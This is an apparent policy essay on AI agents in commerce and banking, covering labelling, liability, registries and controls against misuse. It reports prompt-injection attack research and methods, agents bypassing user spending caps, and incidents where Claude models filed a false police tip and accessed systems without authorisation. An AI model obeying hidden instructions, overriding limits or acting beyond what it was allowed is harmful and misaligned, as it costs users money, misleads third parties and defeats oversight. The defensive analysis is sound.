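A provider gains from labelling its agent only if sites treat labelled agents at least as well as unlabelled ones. Amazon does not promise this in its terms, which gave Perplexity a reason to leave Comet's Assistant unlabelled.

As an invented example, suppose 40 of 100 shops welcome agents. The other 60 block any agent they recognise, but they catch only a third of those without labels. A labelled agent could then shop at 40 sites and an unlabelled one at 80. That gap would shrink if more shops admitted labelled agents, and disappear if shops caught every unlabelled one. Providers also have to consider lawsuits and the anger of customers whose accounts a shop has closed.

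Whether a provider benefits from labelling its agent depends on where the agent runs. An agent in the provider's cloud usually sends requests from data-centre addresses, which bot-detection systems already treat as suspicious, so a label does it little harm and may help it gain access. That may be one reason OpenAI signs Operator's requests. An agent in the customer's browser looks like the customer unless it is labelled. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity also gave browser agents a stronger defence against hacking claims, which probably reduced the pressure on their providers to use labels.

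Each shop's policy affects other shops. A shop that blocks every labelled agent benefits immediately, but it also gives providers a reason to drop the label everywhere. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which developers soon find ways around each new defence. If honest providers stop labelling, an unsigned request could come from a shopper, a shopper's agent or a scalper. Meunier and Major soundly advise sites to conclude nothing about a sender from a missing signature, but this doesn't help a shop decide whether to let the request through.

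### Identification with a right of entry

PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, requires intermediaries to identify themselves to banks with certificates, and requires banks to give them access. This gives intermediaries a reason to identify themselves, at least where regulators enforce the banks' duty.

No general agent scheme obliges a site to admit an authorised agent. Meunier and Major leave each site to decide how it treats signed and unsigned requests. Visa can approve an agent, but Lohe and Allen describe merchants using the signed label to decide whether to deal with it. South and colleagues' credential proves to a shop that the customer gave permission, but the shop can still refuse the agent. Providers with a European licence to read payment accounts do have a right of access, but it comes from banking law and applies only to banks.

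Two proposals would add the missing duty. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify their purpose and the people who authorised them. In return, platforms would disclose how they treat agents and restrict them only to prevent concrete harms, using the least restrictive means. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that each request name the agent, the person it represents and its intent. The agent would inherit that person's access rights, and sites would limit the rate of its requests instead of blocking it. A technical standard can give sites the information these proposals need, but only a law or a contract could make an unwilling site take part.

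### Objections to registries

Naming the customer in every request would make tracking easier. A person can now browse a shop's site without an account, but under Bandara and colleagues' proposal the agent would declare whom it represented. Several shops could then compare records and follow one person from site to site. For this reason, Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to an individual and recommend keys that represent a company or a role.

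That works when thousands of customers share one provider's key. It works less well for someone who runs their own agent, because the agent's address then identifies one person. One of the draft's examples is an agent for "Alice" whose address contains her name. Changing the key would not hide her, because the address is designed to stay the same.

South and colleagues suggest a partial remedy called selective disclosure, in which the agent reveals only the facts a site needs. An agent might prove that it has a customer's permission while browsing and reveal the customer's identity at checkout, when the shop needs a name and address anyway. Web Bot Auth does not support selective disclosure, and a shop that wants to build customer profiles would have no reason to ask for less information.

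Registries also give power to whoever keeps the list. Visa decides which agents get its keys, and it has little commercial reason to favour an agent designed to pay by bank transfer. Cloudflare helps write the signing standard, checks signatures for shops and sells tools for building agents. Bandara and colleagues put Cloudflare's share of global internet traffic at over 16%, so one of its default settings can block an agent from many sites at once. Start-ups and hobbyists might find it hard to get approval, and a private registry need not offer the appeals a public regulator would.

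Web Bot Auth needs no central registry. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, and a shop can rely on several lists or keep its own. But a signature does not show whether an unfamiliar agent is trustworthy, so many shops will rely on someone else's judgment. If competing lists published their admission rules, a provider rejected by one could apply to another. But it would also be harder to tell a careful registry from one that admits anyone who pays.

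## Who is accountable when an intermediary causes harm?

When an intermediary wrongly moves money, legal liability usually depends first on whether the customer authorised the transfer. In the US, the customer's bank normally refunds a theft but may refuse to refund a mistake by an app the customer trusted. In the EU, the bank refunds first and can then make a licensed intermediary repay it. Customers who run an AI agent on their own computer will probably bear the cost of its mistakes.

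Suppose a customer has connected a bill-paying app to their bank account, and $500 goes to a company they don't owe. A thief may have stolen the login from the app, or the app may have misread a bill. A company that receives money by mistake usually has to return it, but a thief will have disappeared, so the customer turns to the bank.

### The $500 transfer in the US

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, makes banks refund unauthorised electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The bank has ten business days to investigate after the customer reports the transfer, or up to 45 days if it credits the money provisionally. It has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer, and it can't refuse a refund because the customer was careless.

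A customer who reports a stolen password within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Waiting longer can raise that limit to $500, the full amount taken in this case.

If a thief made the transfer, the customer should get a refund. CFPB staff guidance in 2021 took the same view of transfers made by thieves who trick customers into giving them a password.

Liability is harder to settle when the app makes a mistake. Regulation E does not protect customers against transfers by someone to whom they "furnished" the means of access, unless they have told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. In the official commentary's example, a customer who gives a family member or co-worker a card and permission to make transfers is fully liable if that person takes more than agreed. A bank can argue that an app with the customer's password is in the same position.

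The customer's best reply is that the commentary describes someone who hands over access and also grants authority to make transfers. A person who gave a budgeting app a password so it could read a balance never granted that authority. The reply is much weaker for a bill-paying app, because the customer asked it to move money. A read-only access token avoids the argument, since it can't move money.

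A customer who loses this argument still has a claim against the app, and Regulation E occasionally strengthens that claim. A company that has no agreement with the customer's bank, but issues its own card or other means of access to the account, has to investigate errors and make refunds itself.

Whether a bank can get back what it refunded depends on how the money left the account. Many apps collect payments by ACH debit, in which the app's bank pulls the money from the customer's bank. The ACH network's rules let the customer's bank return an unauthorised consumer debit within about 60 days. The app's bank then has to collect from the app or take the loss.

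But if the app logged in with the customer's password and sent the money from the bank's own payment page, the customer's bank has no such right of return. To recover the loss, it needs a contract with the aggregator or app that covers it, or it has to sue. Banks and aggregators now negotiate liability and insurance in their API agreements, though a promise to pay is worth little if the company has run out of money. Few of these agreements cover payments made through an API, because most North American banks have not built that function for outside companies, according to FDX (2026).

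### The same transfer in the EU

If the customer's bank is in the EU and the app is a payment initiator licensed under PSD2, the customer has up to 13 months to report the transfer. The bank must refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority in writing.

The bank can then claim the money from the payment initiator, which must repay the bank immediately if liable. The initiator has to prove that, in the part of the process it controlled, the payment was properly authenticated, recorded and unaffected by any technical fault. A bank that can't see inside the initiator's systems would struggle to prove the opposite. The bank doesn't need a contract with the initiator to make this claim, which matters because PSD2 doesn't let banks insist on one.

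Payment initiators must also hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee, so that a small company can still pay. The European Banking Authority's formula for the minimum cover accounts for past claims and the number and value of payments the company initiates. Account information services, which only read data, also need insurance against unauthorised or fraudulent access to it.

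The refund right is less helpful when the app has misread a bill. The customer normally has to approve the amount and payee of each payment. A customer who taps "approve" without reading the screen has probably authorised the wrong transfer, and the bank then has no duty to refund it as unauthorised. Customers will catch some of an app's errors at this step, but they bear the cost of those they miss unless they can recover the money from the app.

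### The same transfer by the customer's own agent

Finally, suppose the customer downloads an open-source AI agent, runs it on a laptop and lets it log in to the bank. The agent misreads a bill and sends the $500. No company operates the agent, and open-source licences typically disclaim any warranty, so the customer has little chance of recovering anything from its developers.

In the US, the bank could argue that the customer made any transfer initiated by their AI agent. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it, and software is not a person. When the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity, it described an agent as a tool and treated the user as the one accessing the site. The bank could borrow that reasoning, although the case was about hacking law.

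It is less clear what happens if an attacker tricks the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a fake invoice. One view is that the attacker used the agent to control the account, much as a thief would use a stolen password, so the bank should refund the money. The other is that the customer, acting through a tool, was deceived into sending it, and Regulation E generally doesn't protect customers who are tricked into making a payment themselves. Both views are reasonable. The rule is much older than these agents, and its wording doesn't make clear which one applies.

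In the EU, the approval step should stop an agent from paying by itself unless the customer has also given it the phone or codes used for approval. PSD2 requires customers to take reasonable care of their security details, and a grossly negligent customer can bear the whole loss. Banks would probably argue that giving all of those details to an experimental program is grossly negligent.

### FDX's three roles for agents

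FDX sorts the agents that use bank data into three roles by how they are involved in the connection. It warns that one agent may take on several roles in a single session.

An AI agent can act as an API client. For example, a budgeting company might replace the script that collects transactions every night with an agent that decides which accounts to query and which dates to cover. The chain of responsibility barely changes, because the agent uses the credentials the bank already gave the company, and the company still answers to the bank under their contract.

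Companies that advised FDX disagreed on whether banks need anything more. Some wanted a signal showing which agent had acted, to help trace errors and assign accountability. Others thought contracts and registration already do this, because agents "have no independent standing". The second group is right about who should pay, but a record of which agent acted would still help a company find the error and stop it from happening again.

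The chain gets longer if the budgeting company sends customers' transactions to an outside model company for processing. The bank may have no contract with the model company, and the customer may never have heard of it. If the data leaks from the model company, the customer's obvious claim is against the budgeting company, which then has to pursue the model company under whatever contract they have.

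FDX suggests sending the model less data. For instance, an agent can ask the model to categorise a merchant code without sending it the customer's transactions. This reduces the harm a leak could do, which is more reliable than trying to recover money afterwards. It also helps when a customer withdraws permission. Cancelling an access token stops the agent from receiving new data, but the agent may already have stored summaries of months of transactions in its memory, and these are harder to find and delete than a database record.

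FDX describes an AI system as layers that may each belong to a different company: the screen the customer uses, the software that coordinates the work, the tools that fetch data, and the model. If $500 goes missing, each company can plausibly blame another. Customers often turn to their bank even if the failure happened elsewhere.

An agent acting as a consent manager looks after the customer's permissions. In an example from FDX, a customer connects a bank account to a budgeting app and tells an assistant to keep it connected. The assistant renews the permission a year later without asking. Six months after that, the app requests access to the customer's investment accounts, and the assistant approves the request as consistent with the customer's goals. Three years after the original instruction, nobody has consulted the customer again.

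Requiring customers to renew a permission is meant to make them reconsider it. If software renews it for them, the bank's record of consent no longer shows that a person made a decision. In a dispute, both the bank and the customer would have weaker evidence of what the customer had agreed to.

It also matters who runs the assistant. If the budgeting app built it, the company that wants the data is in effect approving its own request. An independent assistant that the customer picked at least doesn't have that conflict of interest.

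FDX mentions delegations that expire and a fresh login for risky steps. These would limit how far an assistant can depart from the original instruction, but customers would have to respond to more prompts. Ankit Agarwal, of the agent-payments company Skyfire, said at FDX's July webinar that broad mandates based on a customer's stated intent can be "dubious", because the customer and the company receiving the mandate may understand it differently over a long conversation.

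An agent can log in with the customer's username and password and read the bank's pages, as older scrapers did. If a company runs the agent, the customer can pursue that company, though the bank may not know who it is. If the agent runs on the customer's device, there may be no company to hold responsible.

FDX found that certain popular tools from major model providers refuse to log in to a bank and collect transactions, while open-source tools will still do it. Banks report that this automated traffic is growing and is harder to detect than ordinary large-scale scraping. The refusals protect the providers from liability and keep some customers from taking a risk, but they leave customers who still want the task done with tools that no one takes responsibility for.

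### What agent providers and card networks cover

Customers who try to recover the $500 from an agent provider will first face the limits in its terms. OpenAI's US consumer terms in 2025 capped the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms used the same $100 figure but counted only six months of payments. A customer on a $20 monthly plan could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and only after proving that the company was liable. Both companies also provided their services "as is", without promising that they would work correctly. Courts do not always enforce such limits, and European consumer law restricts them.

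Credit cards give customers better protection against theft. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it doesn't count a purchase as unauthorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. If a customer gives an agent a card to buy one pan and it buys ten, the shop may have been entitled to assume the agent could buy ten.

Card networks' dispute rules do not obviously help when an agent orders the wrong quantity. Visa sorts disputes into fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors and consumer disputes, such as goods that never arrived or were not as described. If an agent orders ten pans by mistake and all ten arrive as described, the customer's complaint doesn't fit any of these categories well. Even a signed mandate from the customer would not by itself decide whether the shop, the card issuer or the agent provider should pay.

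The practical remedy is often the shop's returns policy. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant remains the seller of record and handles refunds as it would for any other order. The customer can send nine pans back. A mistaken bank transfer has no equivalent remedy, because the customer has received nothing to return.

### Laws on AI mistakes

The first laws and rulings on AI mistakes mostly stop companies from blaming the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Because the chatbot worked for the airline, the ruling gives little guidance on agents that work for customers.

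California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies the same principle more widely. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether they were at fault or caused the loss, so the law removes one defense but does not create a new right to compensation. Because it covers users as well as developers, a customer whose agent harms somebody else cannot use that defense either.

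The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so someone harmed by defective software does not have to prove that its maker was negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A customer might have a claim under it if an agent destroyed their family photos, but not if the agent sent $500 to the wrong company. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on civil liability for AI.

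The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 still applies to online contracts. It recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Congress did not say when a mistaken action is attributable to that person, so that question remains a matter for ordinary contract and agency law.

### A false tip to the police

The customer in these examples at least sees the missing $500 on a bank statement, but some people harmed by an agent have no such record. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No customer had asked for the tip; Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

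The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Little harm followed because the spam filter stopped the tip. If it had reached detectives, they could have spent weeks following it, and a victim's family might have heard that somebody had come forward.

The department said technology companies must take every necessary step to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. It also called the delay unacceptable, The Business Times reported. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

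The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, and accessed data that was restricted or required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

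Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police account supports this for Philadelphia. The judgment is harder to check for the other cases because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and also to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic had also taken months to find a more serious case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of the models' activity. In August it came across records that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic deserves credit for looking again and publishing what it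 found, but an organisation that doesn't know a model has entered its systems depends entirely on the provider to do this.

A delay like the one in Philadelphia could cost a bank customer money. Suppose an agent makes a wrong transfer on 18 July and the customer doesn't notice it on the statement sent on 31 July. Under Regulation E, the customer has 60 days from the statement, until 29 September, to report the error. If the provider gives notice on 7 October, the bank no longer has to follow the usual timetable for investigating and crediting the money. The customer also bears the cost of any further unauthorised transfers made after the 60 days and before the report, if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented them.

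### Who should pay?

Making users pay for their agents' mistakes is the simplest rule, and it gives them a reason to choose a careful agent and set tight limits. It is fair enough when the user runs the agent and has given it a vague instruction such as "pay whatever is due". But users can't test how often a model misreads bills, and a $500 loss matters far more to a household than to a provider with millions of subscribers. Users may also be unable to pay if their agent harms someone else.

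Agent providers can do more to prevent mistakes because they have the records and one correction can protect all their users. The main objection to making them liable is that customers might blame the agent for instructions they gave and later regretted. Providers could also respond by raising prices or refusing more tasks, which would send some people to open-source agents with no provider.

Signed instructions would help with the first problem. The provider could be liable when its agent exceeds the recorded limits, and the customer when the agent stays within them. That would settle the case of ten pans instead of one, but not "pay whatever is due", because the only thing on record would be that the customer had left the decision to the agent.

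Licensing with compulsory insurance lets victims be compensated even when the provider has no money, and it can cover victims who have no contract with the provider. The EU already requires this of payment initiators. The costs fall hardest on start-ups, and insurers will find it difficult to price cover for agents until providers publish how often their agents go wrong. Licensing can't do much about programs that customers download and run themselves.

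Contracts are quicker to arrange than statutes and can include details that a statute would leave out, such as how long to keep activity logs. The agreements between banks and aggregators show that contracts can work when both sides know each other and deal with each other constantly. But the Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic and no reason to expect to need one.

The EU's arrangement has the strongest case for payments, because customers get refunds while the companies that hold the records argue over who was at fault. Banks would reasonably object to refunding agents' mistakes if they couldn't recover the money, so the arrangement needs an identifiable provider with insurance or enough money to pay. An agent running on the customer's own laptop has no such provider. Banks could still refund those customers if an attacker hijacked their agent, as they refund other thefts,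 with customers bearing the cost of ordinary mistakes.

Refund rules would not help the police department, which lost no money but needed to hear about the tip sooner. A legal deadline for telling affected organisations would help, but if it ran only from the day the provider discovered the problem, a provider could avoid it by never checking. The law would also have to require providers to search their own records for harm to outsiders. Signed requests would let a site trace a suspicious visit back to the provider without waiting for that search.

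## How can misuse be stopped without blocking everyone's agents?

The most selective way to stop misuse is to limit what each customer can do, whatever software they use, and to verify their identity only when something scarce is on sale. Banning agents or using software to detect them is less selective, because it mostly catches agents that identify themselves honestly. No single control is enough, because the agent's user may be the culprit in one case and the victim in another.

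### Three kinds of misuse

Abuse is misuse that the user intends. For example, a broker's agent buys tickets in bulk, a fraudster's agent tests stolen card numbers, or a data company's agent copies a shop's whole catalogue. The agent follows its instructions and harms the site or its other customers.

Overreach happens when an honest user's agent does more than the user wanted. In an example from FDX, a customer lets an agent read a checking account. The agent starts querying the bank every five minutes instead of once a day, and downloads the full transaction history each time. The customer's permission covers all 288 daily downloads.

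Hijacking happens when an outsider takes control of the agent, usually by prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. An attacker could hide a line in a product review saying that the shop now requires a minimum order of ten pans. Other injections are disguised as system notices or requests for verification.

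An honest user will gladly accept a spending cap on an agent, because it protects against overreach and limits the loss if the agent is hijacked. But the cap won't stop a broker who uses agents to buy up tickets, because the broker will set it high enough to cover the purchases.

### How often hidden instructions work

Most injections already on the web don't work very well. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied injections that a browser agent found on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, the maker of Comet. The team planted the injections in copies of web pages, gave seven AI models ordinary tasks on those pages, and checked whether each model did what the attacker wanted. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. Even the lowest rate matters on a busy site,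 because about 49 of every 10,000 visiting agents would obey the attacker.

The success rate rose steeply when the researchers let an automated attacker study each failure and rewrite the text, with up to 64 attempts per task. These attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five models. Attacks meant to make the agent change something, rather than just give a false answer, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5, 29% against GPT-5.5, and at least 59% against each of the others. A real attacker could practise in much the same way by running a consumer agent on a private copy of the page.

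Other tests are more reassuring. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested hand-written attacks on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they browsed, and none of the 140 attempts worked. Saban argues that the high rates in other papers come largely from machine-optimised attack text and from models that are no longer in use. In Anthropic's own tests, browser attacks on its Opus 5 model failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks still succeeded 2% of the time within 15 attempts. The two models that resisted Saban's browser attacks were also easy to hijack as coding agents, so a good result in one setting doesn't guarantee one in another.

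An agent provider can also screen pages for injections before the agent acts on them, but this can produce false alarms. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to spot injections, it flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages, while a small detector they had trained for the job flagged 1% to 7%. Models also sometimes followed injections they could recognise. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had identified that injection as an attack in a separate test.

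### The controls compared

Since some injections will get through, sites and providers also need controls that don't depend on the model's judgment. The table compares seven of them.

| Control | Abuse | Overreach | Hijacking | Wrongly shuts out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket ban on agents | Misses disguised agents | Stops agents that obey it | Stops agents that obey it | Customers with honest agents |
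| Bot detection | Catches careless operators | Stops agents it recognises | Stops agents it recognises | Honest agents, and people it mistakes for bots |
| Rate limits | Slow down harvesting | Stop runaway requests | Little effect | Apps that need frequent updates |
| Purchase limits | Work if each person has one account | Cap the mistake | Cap the loss | Large families and groups |
| Narrow, expiring permissions | Little effect | Strong | Reduce the damage | Customers whose tasks change |
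| Human approval of payments | No effect | Catches what the user notices | Catches what the user notices | Customers who want unattended purchases |
| Penalties after the fact | Deter people whom authorities can find | Little effect | Rarely reach the attacker | Nobody in advance |

### Bans and bot detection

Site owners have reason to worry about automated traffic. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) estimates that programs generated over 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. "Bad bots" alone made up 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*, which covers the same report. Imperva decides which bots to call bad, and it sells bot protection, so it benefits if these numbers alarm site owners.

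Customers' agents accounted for very little AI traffic. HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, found that agents doing browser-style tasks produced about 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. Crawlers gathering training data produced 68%. Pattison and colleagues cite Cloudflare data showing that training scrapers generated up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents. A shop that banned customers' agents to protect its servers would therefore have left most AI traffic in place.

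Such figures probably miss many agents that run in a customer's own browser, because these agents look like people. The share has probably also grown. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) cites network data showing that crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often sites refuse an agent because of its name. In October 2026, they fetched the same pages with two requests that were identical except that one named the Chrome browser and the other named ChatGPT-User, the label OpenAI's software uses when it opens a page for a user. Of 4,705 popular sites that served Chrome, 21% refused ChatGPT-User, while only 0.5% refused a request that named Firefox.

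The refusals put honest agents at a disadvantage. For the AI names tested, about 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same simple program called itself Chrome. Of the refusals of user-directed agents, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not forbid those agents, so a developer who followed the file on those sites would still have been blocked.

But many of these sites were probably refusing impostors. Chen and colleagues used the labels of AI companies they had no connection with, so a cautious site had reason to distrust them. They then used Anthropic's real page-fetching tool, which connects from addresses that Anthropic publishes, to try to open 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. The tool retrieved 77% of the pages and skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a publisher's opt-out. Sites blocked only 2%. The 21% figure is therefore an upper bound for a well-known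 provider, while a hobbyist or start-up without recognised addresses is likely to face a rate closer to 21%. Signed requests, which some providers already send, could narrow that gap, since a signature doesn't depend on owning a known range of addresses.

Automated programs that openly identified themselves could not read the home page at 105 (19%) of the 555 merchants' sites checked by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues. The share was 29% among retailers and 43% among the 35 travel sites, but only 8% among sports and venue sites. These tests measured only reading, and buying is likely to be harder. The sample came from client lists published by two payment processors, so it may not represent shops in general.

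Detection also affects people who have nothing to do with AI agents. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with automated browsers like those researchers use to study the web. Between 7% and 15% of the sites blocked them, depending on the browser's settings, and bot detection accounted for 82% of the blocks. The study didn't compare these results with those of people browsing by hand, so it can't show how often detectors block real customers.

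### Limits, permissions and approvals

A rate limit controls how often a customer or program can make requests, regardless of what is making them. A limit on requests per second would not restrict the agent in FDX's example, which makes only one request every five minutes. A daily limit would. Under the EU's rule on unattended access to bank accounts, the agent's 288 downloads a day would fall to four unless the bank allowed more. But an app meant to warn customers before their money runs out might then warn them too late. Harvesters can get around both kinds of limit by spreading their requests over many accounts or addresses.

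A purchase limit does the same for quantities. If a shop sells at most three pans to a customer, an agent that misreads the order or falls for a hidden instruction can't buy ten. The shop doesn't need to know that an agent is involved. A restaurant buying twelve pans would need another route, such as a trade account, which the shop can offer without letting everyone order in bulk.

Permissions protect users better when they are narrow and expire, because a hijacked agent can't use authority it doesn't have. An attacker who hijacks an agent with a one-week token to read one account can learn the balance but can't move the money. Limits also work better when the agent can't change them. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten leading models, and nine bypassed policies that users had set and lifted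 spending caps. A cap is much safer with the customer's bank, card issuer or shop, which can refuse the payment whatever the agent decides, than in a settings file that the agent can edit.

None of this stops abuse, since the person who grants the permissions is the one who intends the harm.

Human approval of payments has the same weakness, because a fraudster will approve the fraud. It can catch an agent's mistakes and some hijackings, as long as the customer sees the true amount and payee. FDX warns that a prompt injection can make an agent misrepresent its actions to its user, so the agent's own summary might describe an order for ten pans as an order for one. The approval screen should therefore come from the bank or card issuer.

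People who see too many prompts stop reading them, so a bank might let an agent pay the usual electricity company up to a set amount and ask the customer only about new payees. Customers who want an agent to buy something the moment its price drops should be able to approve the purchase in advance, since they could otherwise miss it if the request arrived while they were asleep.

Penalties have a great advantage over the other controls because they block nobody in advance. But they work only if authorities can find the offender and the offender has something to lose. The FTC says that Elite Events got past ticket limits for more than 2,400 events, and that its owners talked openly about their circumvention software in a CBS documentary in April 2025. The owners paid only $300,000 under the BOTS Act. Somebody who hides instructions for agents in a product review under a false name will be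 much harder to find. When an agent overreaches, penalizing its user makes little sense, but making providers liable would give them a reason to build better agents.

### A sale of 10,000 seats

Suppose a hall puts 10,000 seats on sale and limits each account to four. The buyers could be 2,500 fans who each send an AI agent to buy four seats, or a single broker who runs 2,500 accounts, each with its own agent. In both cases, the seller receives one order for four seats from each of 2,500 accounts.

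A broker on this scale is realistic. Music Business Worldwide's *Trump targets scalpers* reports that, according to the FTC, Key Investment Group, the Maryland broker in one of the agency's cases, eventually created or obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts. The broker also varied its cards and network addresses, so most of the usual clues would suggest separate buyers.

Even if the seller could recognise every agent perfectly, it would learn only that software placed all 2,500 orders, which is true in both versions. If the broker and the fans use the same product, the signatures on their requests will name the same company. Admitting agents would let in the broker along with the fans, and a ban would turn the fans away too. The broker could also get around a ban by removing the labels or by paying people to click, as Elite Events did with its hundreds of hired buyers.

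A limit tied to a verified person does separate the broker from the fans. The seller checks that each buyer is a different person and sells each one up to four seats, whether the person or an agent places the order. If all 2,500 fans and the broker arrive at the same sale, the broker gets four of the 10,000 seats, which leaves enough for 2,499 of the fans. If the limit applied only to accounts and orders arrived in random sequence, the broker would take about half the hall.

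Ticketmaster has moved partway towards this. Daniel Wall told a US Senate subcommittee in January that each person or company may now have only one account, and that anyone listing tickets on Ticketmaster's resale site must provide a unique taxpayer number (*Testimony of Daniel M. Wall*, 2026). Wall is an executive at Live Nation, Ticketmaster's parent and its co-defendant in the FTC's case. A broker could avoid the taxpayer check by using another resale site.

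Ticketmaster's scale makes false accounts difficult to stop at sign-up. The company receives up to 25 million attempts to open an account each day and rejects 99.7% of them, according to Wall. The remaining 0.3% would be as many as 75,000 accounts a day, some of them from real new customers. Ticketmaster also asks the owners of suspicious accounts to prove their identity, and well over 90% never try. Wall takes this as a sign that they are not real fans. Many probably aren't, but the figure would also include any fan who didn't want to send identity documents to a ticket seller.

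A broker can get around verification by renting other people's identities. If each seat brings $100 of profit on resale, the broker could pay a stranger $50 for the use of their name, buy four seats and still make $350. But finding 2,500 willing strangers is harder than opening 2,500 accounts, and the broker would have to trust each of them to hand over the tickets.

Sellers can also make scalping less profitable by capping the resale price. On Billie Eilish's 2025 tour, Ticketmaster let buyers resell only at the price they had paid, except in three states that forbid such restrictions. According to Wall, buyers transferred all their tickets to someone else in 40% of orders without the restriction and 5% of orders with it. That comparison comes from a company with an interest in controlling resale, and the states may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. Sellers can also enforce the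 cap without knowing whether the buyer used an agent.

### The privacy cost of verification

A fan can now buy a seat with an email address and a payment card. Enforcing a limit per person requires checking that two accounts belong to different people, usually through an identity document, a face or some other trait that is hard to duplicate. If the ticket seller keeps those records, it can connect a legal name to every concert, match or political event that the person attends. Thieves who steal the records also get identity data, and a person can't replace their face the way they can replace a payment card.

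World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, sells one version of this check. Its Concert Kit helps artists reserve tickets for verified people, using checks that range from a selfie to an iris scan, according to Hypebeast's *Sam Altman's Tools for Humanity Launches "Concert Kit" to Battle Ticket Scalpers*. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that World's AgentKit lets verified people pass their proof of being a unique human to an AI agent. This suits the seat sale because the agent can buy the tickets while the limit still applies to the person.

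World had about 18 million verified users when Hypebeast reported on it, so a sale open only to them would exclude most fans, including those who are unwilling to scan an eye or can't pass the check. An artist who reserves only some seats for verified buyers excludes fewer fans, but brokers can still target the rest.

The check doesn't have to reveal the buyer's name to the ticket seller. Pattison and colleagues suggest that on sites people could use anonymously, agents should be able to show that they are authorised without naming their users. An identity service could similarly give the seller a code that works for one sale and proves only that this person hasn't bought already. The fan would still have to enrol with the service, which needs some lasting record to stop the same person from enrolling twice. That may be justified for a stadium concert with ten times more buyers than seats.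 A shop with plenty of saucepans can use an ordinary purchase limit without scanning anyone's face.

### When the official channel is too narrow

Strict permissions can push customers into riskier forms of access. FDX gives the example of an AI assistant that has permission to read a customer's checking account for budgeting. If the customer then asks whether they are paying too much for insurance, the assistant needs the full account history, including payments on the policies, but its permission doesn't cover that history. With an ordinary app, this change of purpose would require a new registration and consent process.

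The assistant can get the answer faster if the customer gives it their bank password, but this is the return to scraping that FDX warns about. The password lets the assistant open all of the customer's accounts at that bank and possibly move money. If a hidden instruction hijacks the assistant, the attacker gains the same access and can do the damage that the bank's narrow permission was meant to limit.

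Making it easy to add small permissions would be better than making every permission broad, which would avoid the problem but remove the protection. The bank could show the customer a single request to share the insurance payments for one day, after which the permission would expire automatically. Customers would see more prompts, so a bank would have to limit them to requests that reveal something new or allow the agent to do more.

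FDX asks whether making the API more attractive to developers would be a more durable response than detection alone. It probably would be for honest agents, because their developers use passwords to get a task done and would have less need to if the API could do it. A better API would not satisfy someone who wants to take more than the customer agreed to share. A bank with a good API therefore still needs to watch its login page, but a larger share of the automated traffic there would be worth blocking.

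## Should a site be free to refuse its customers' agents?

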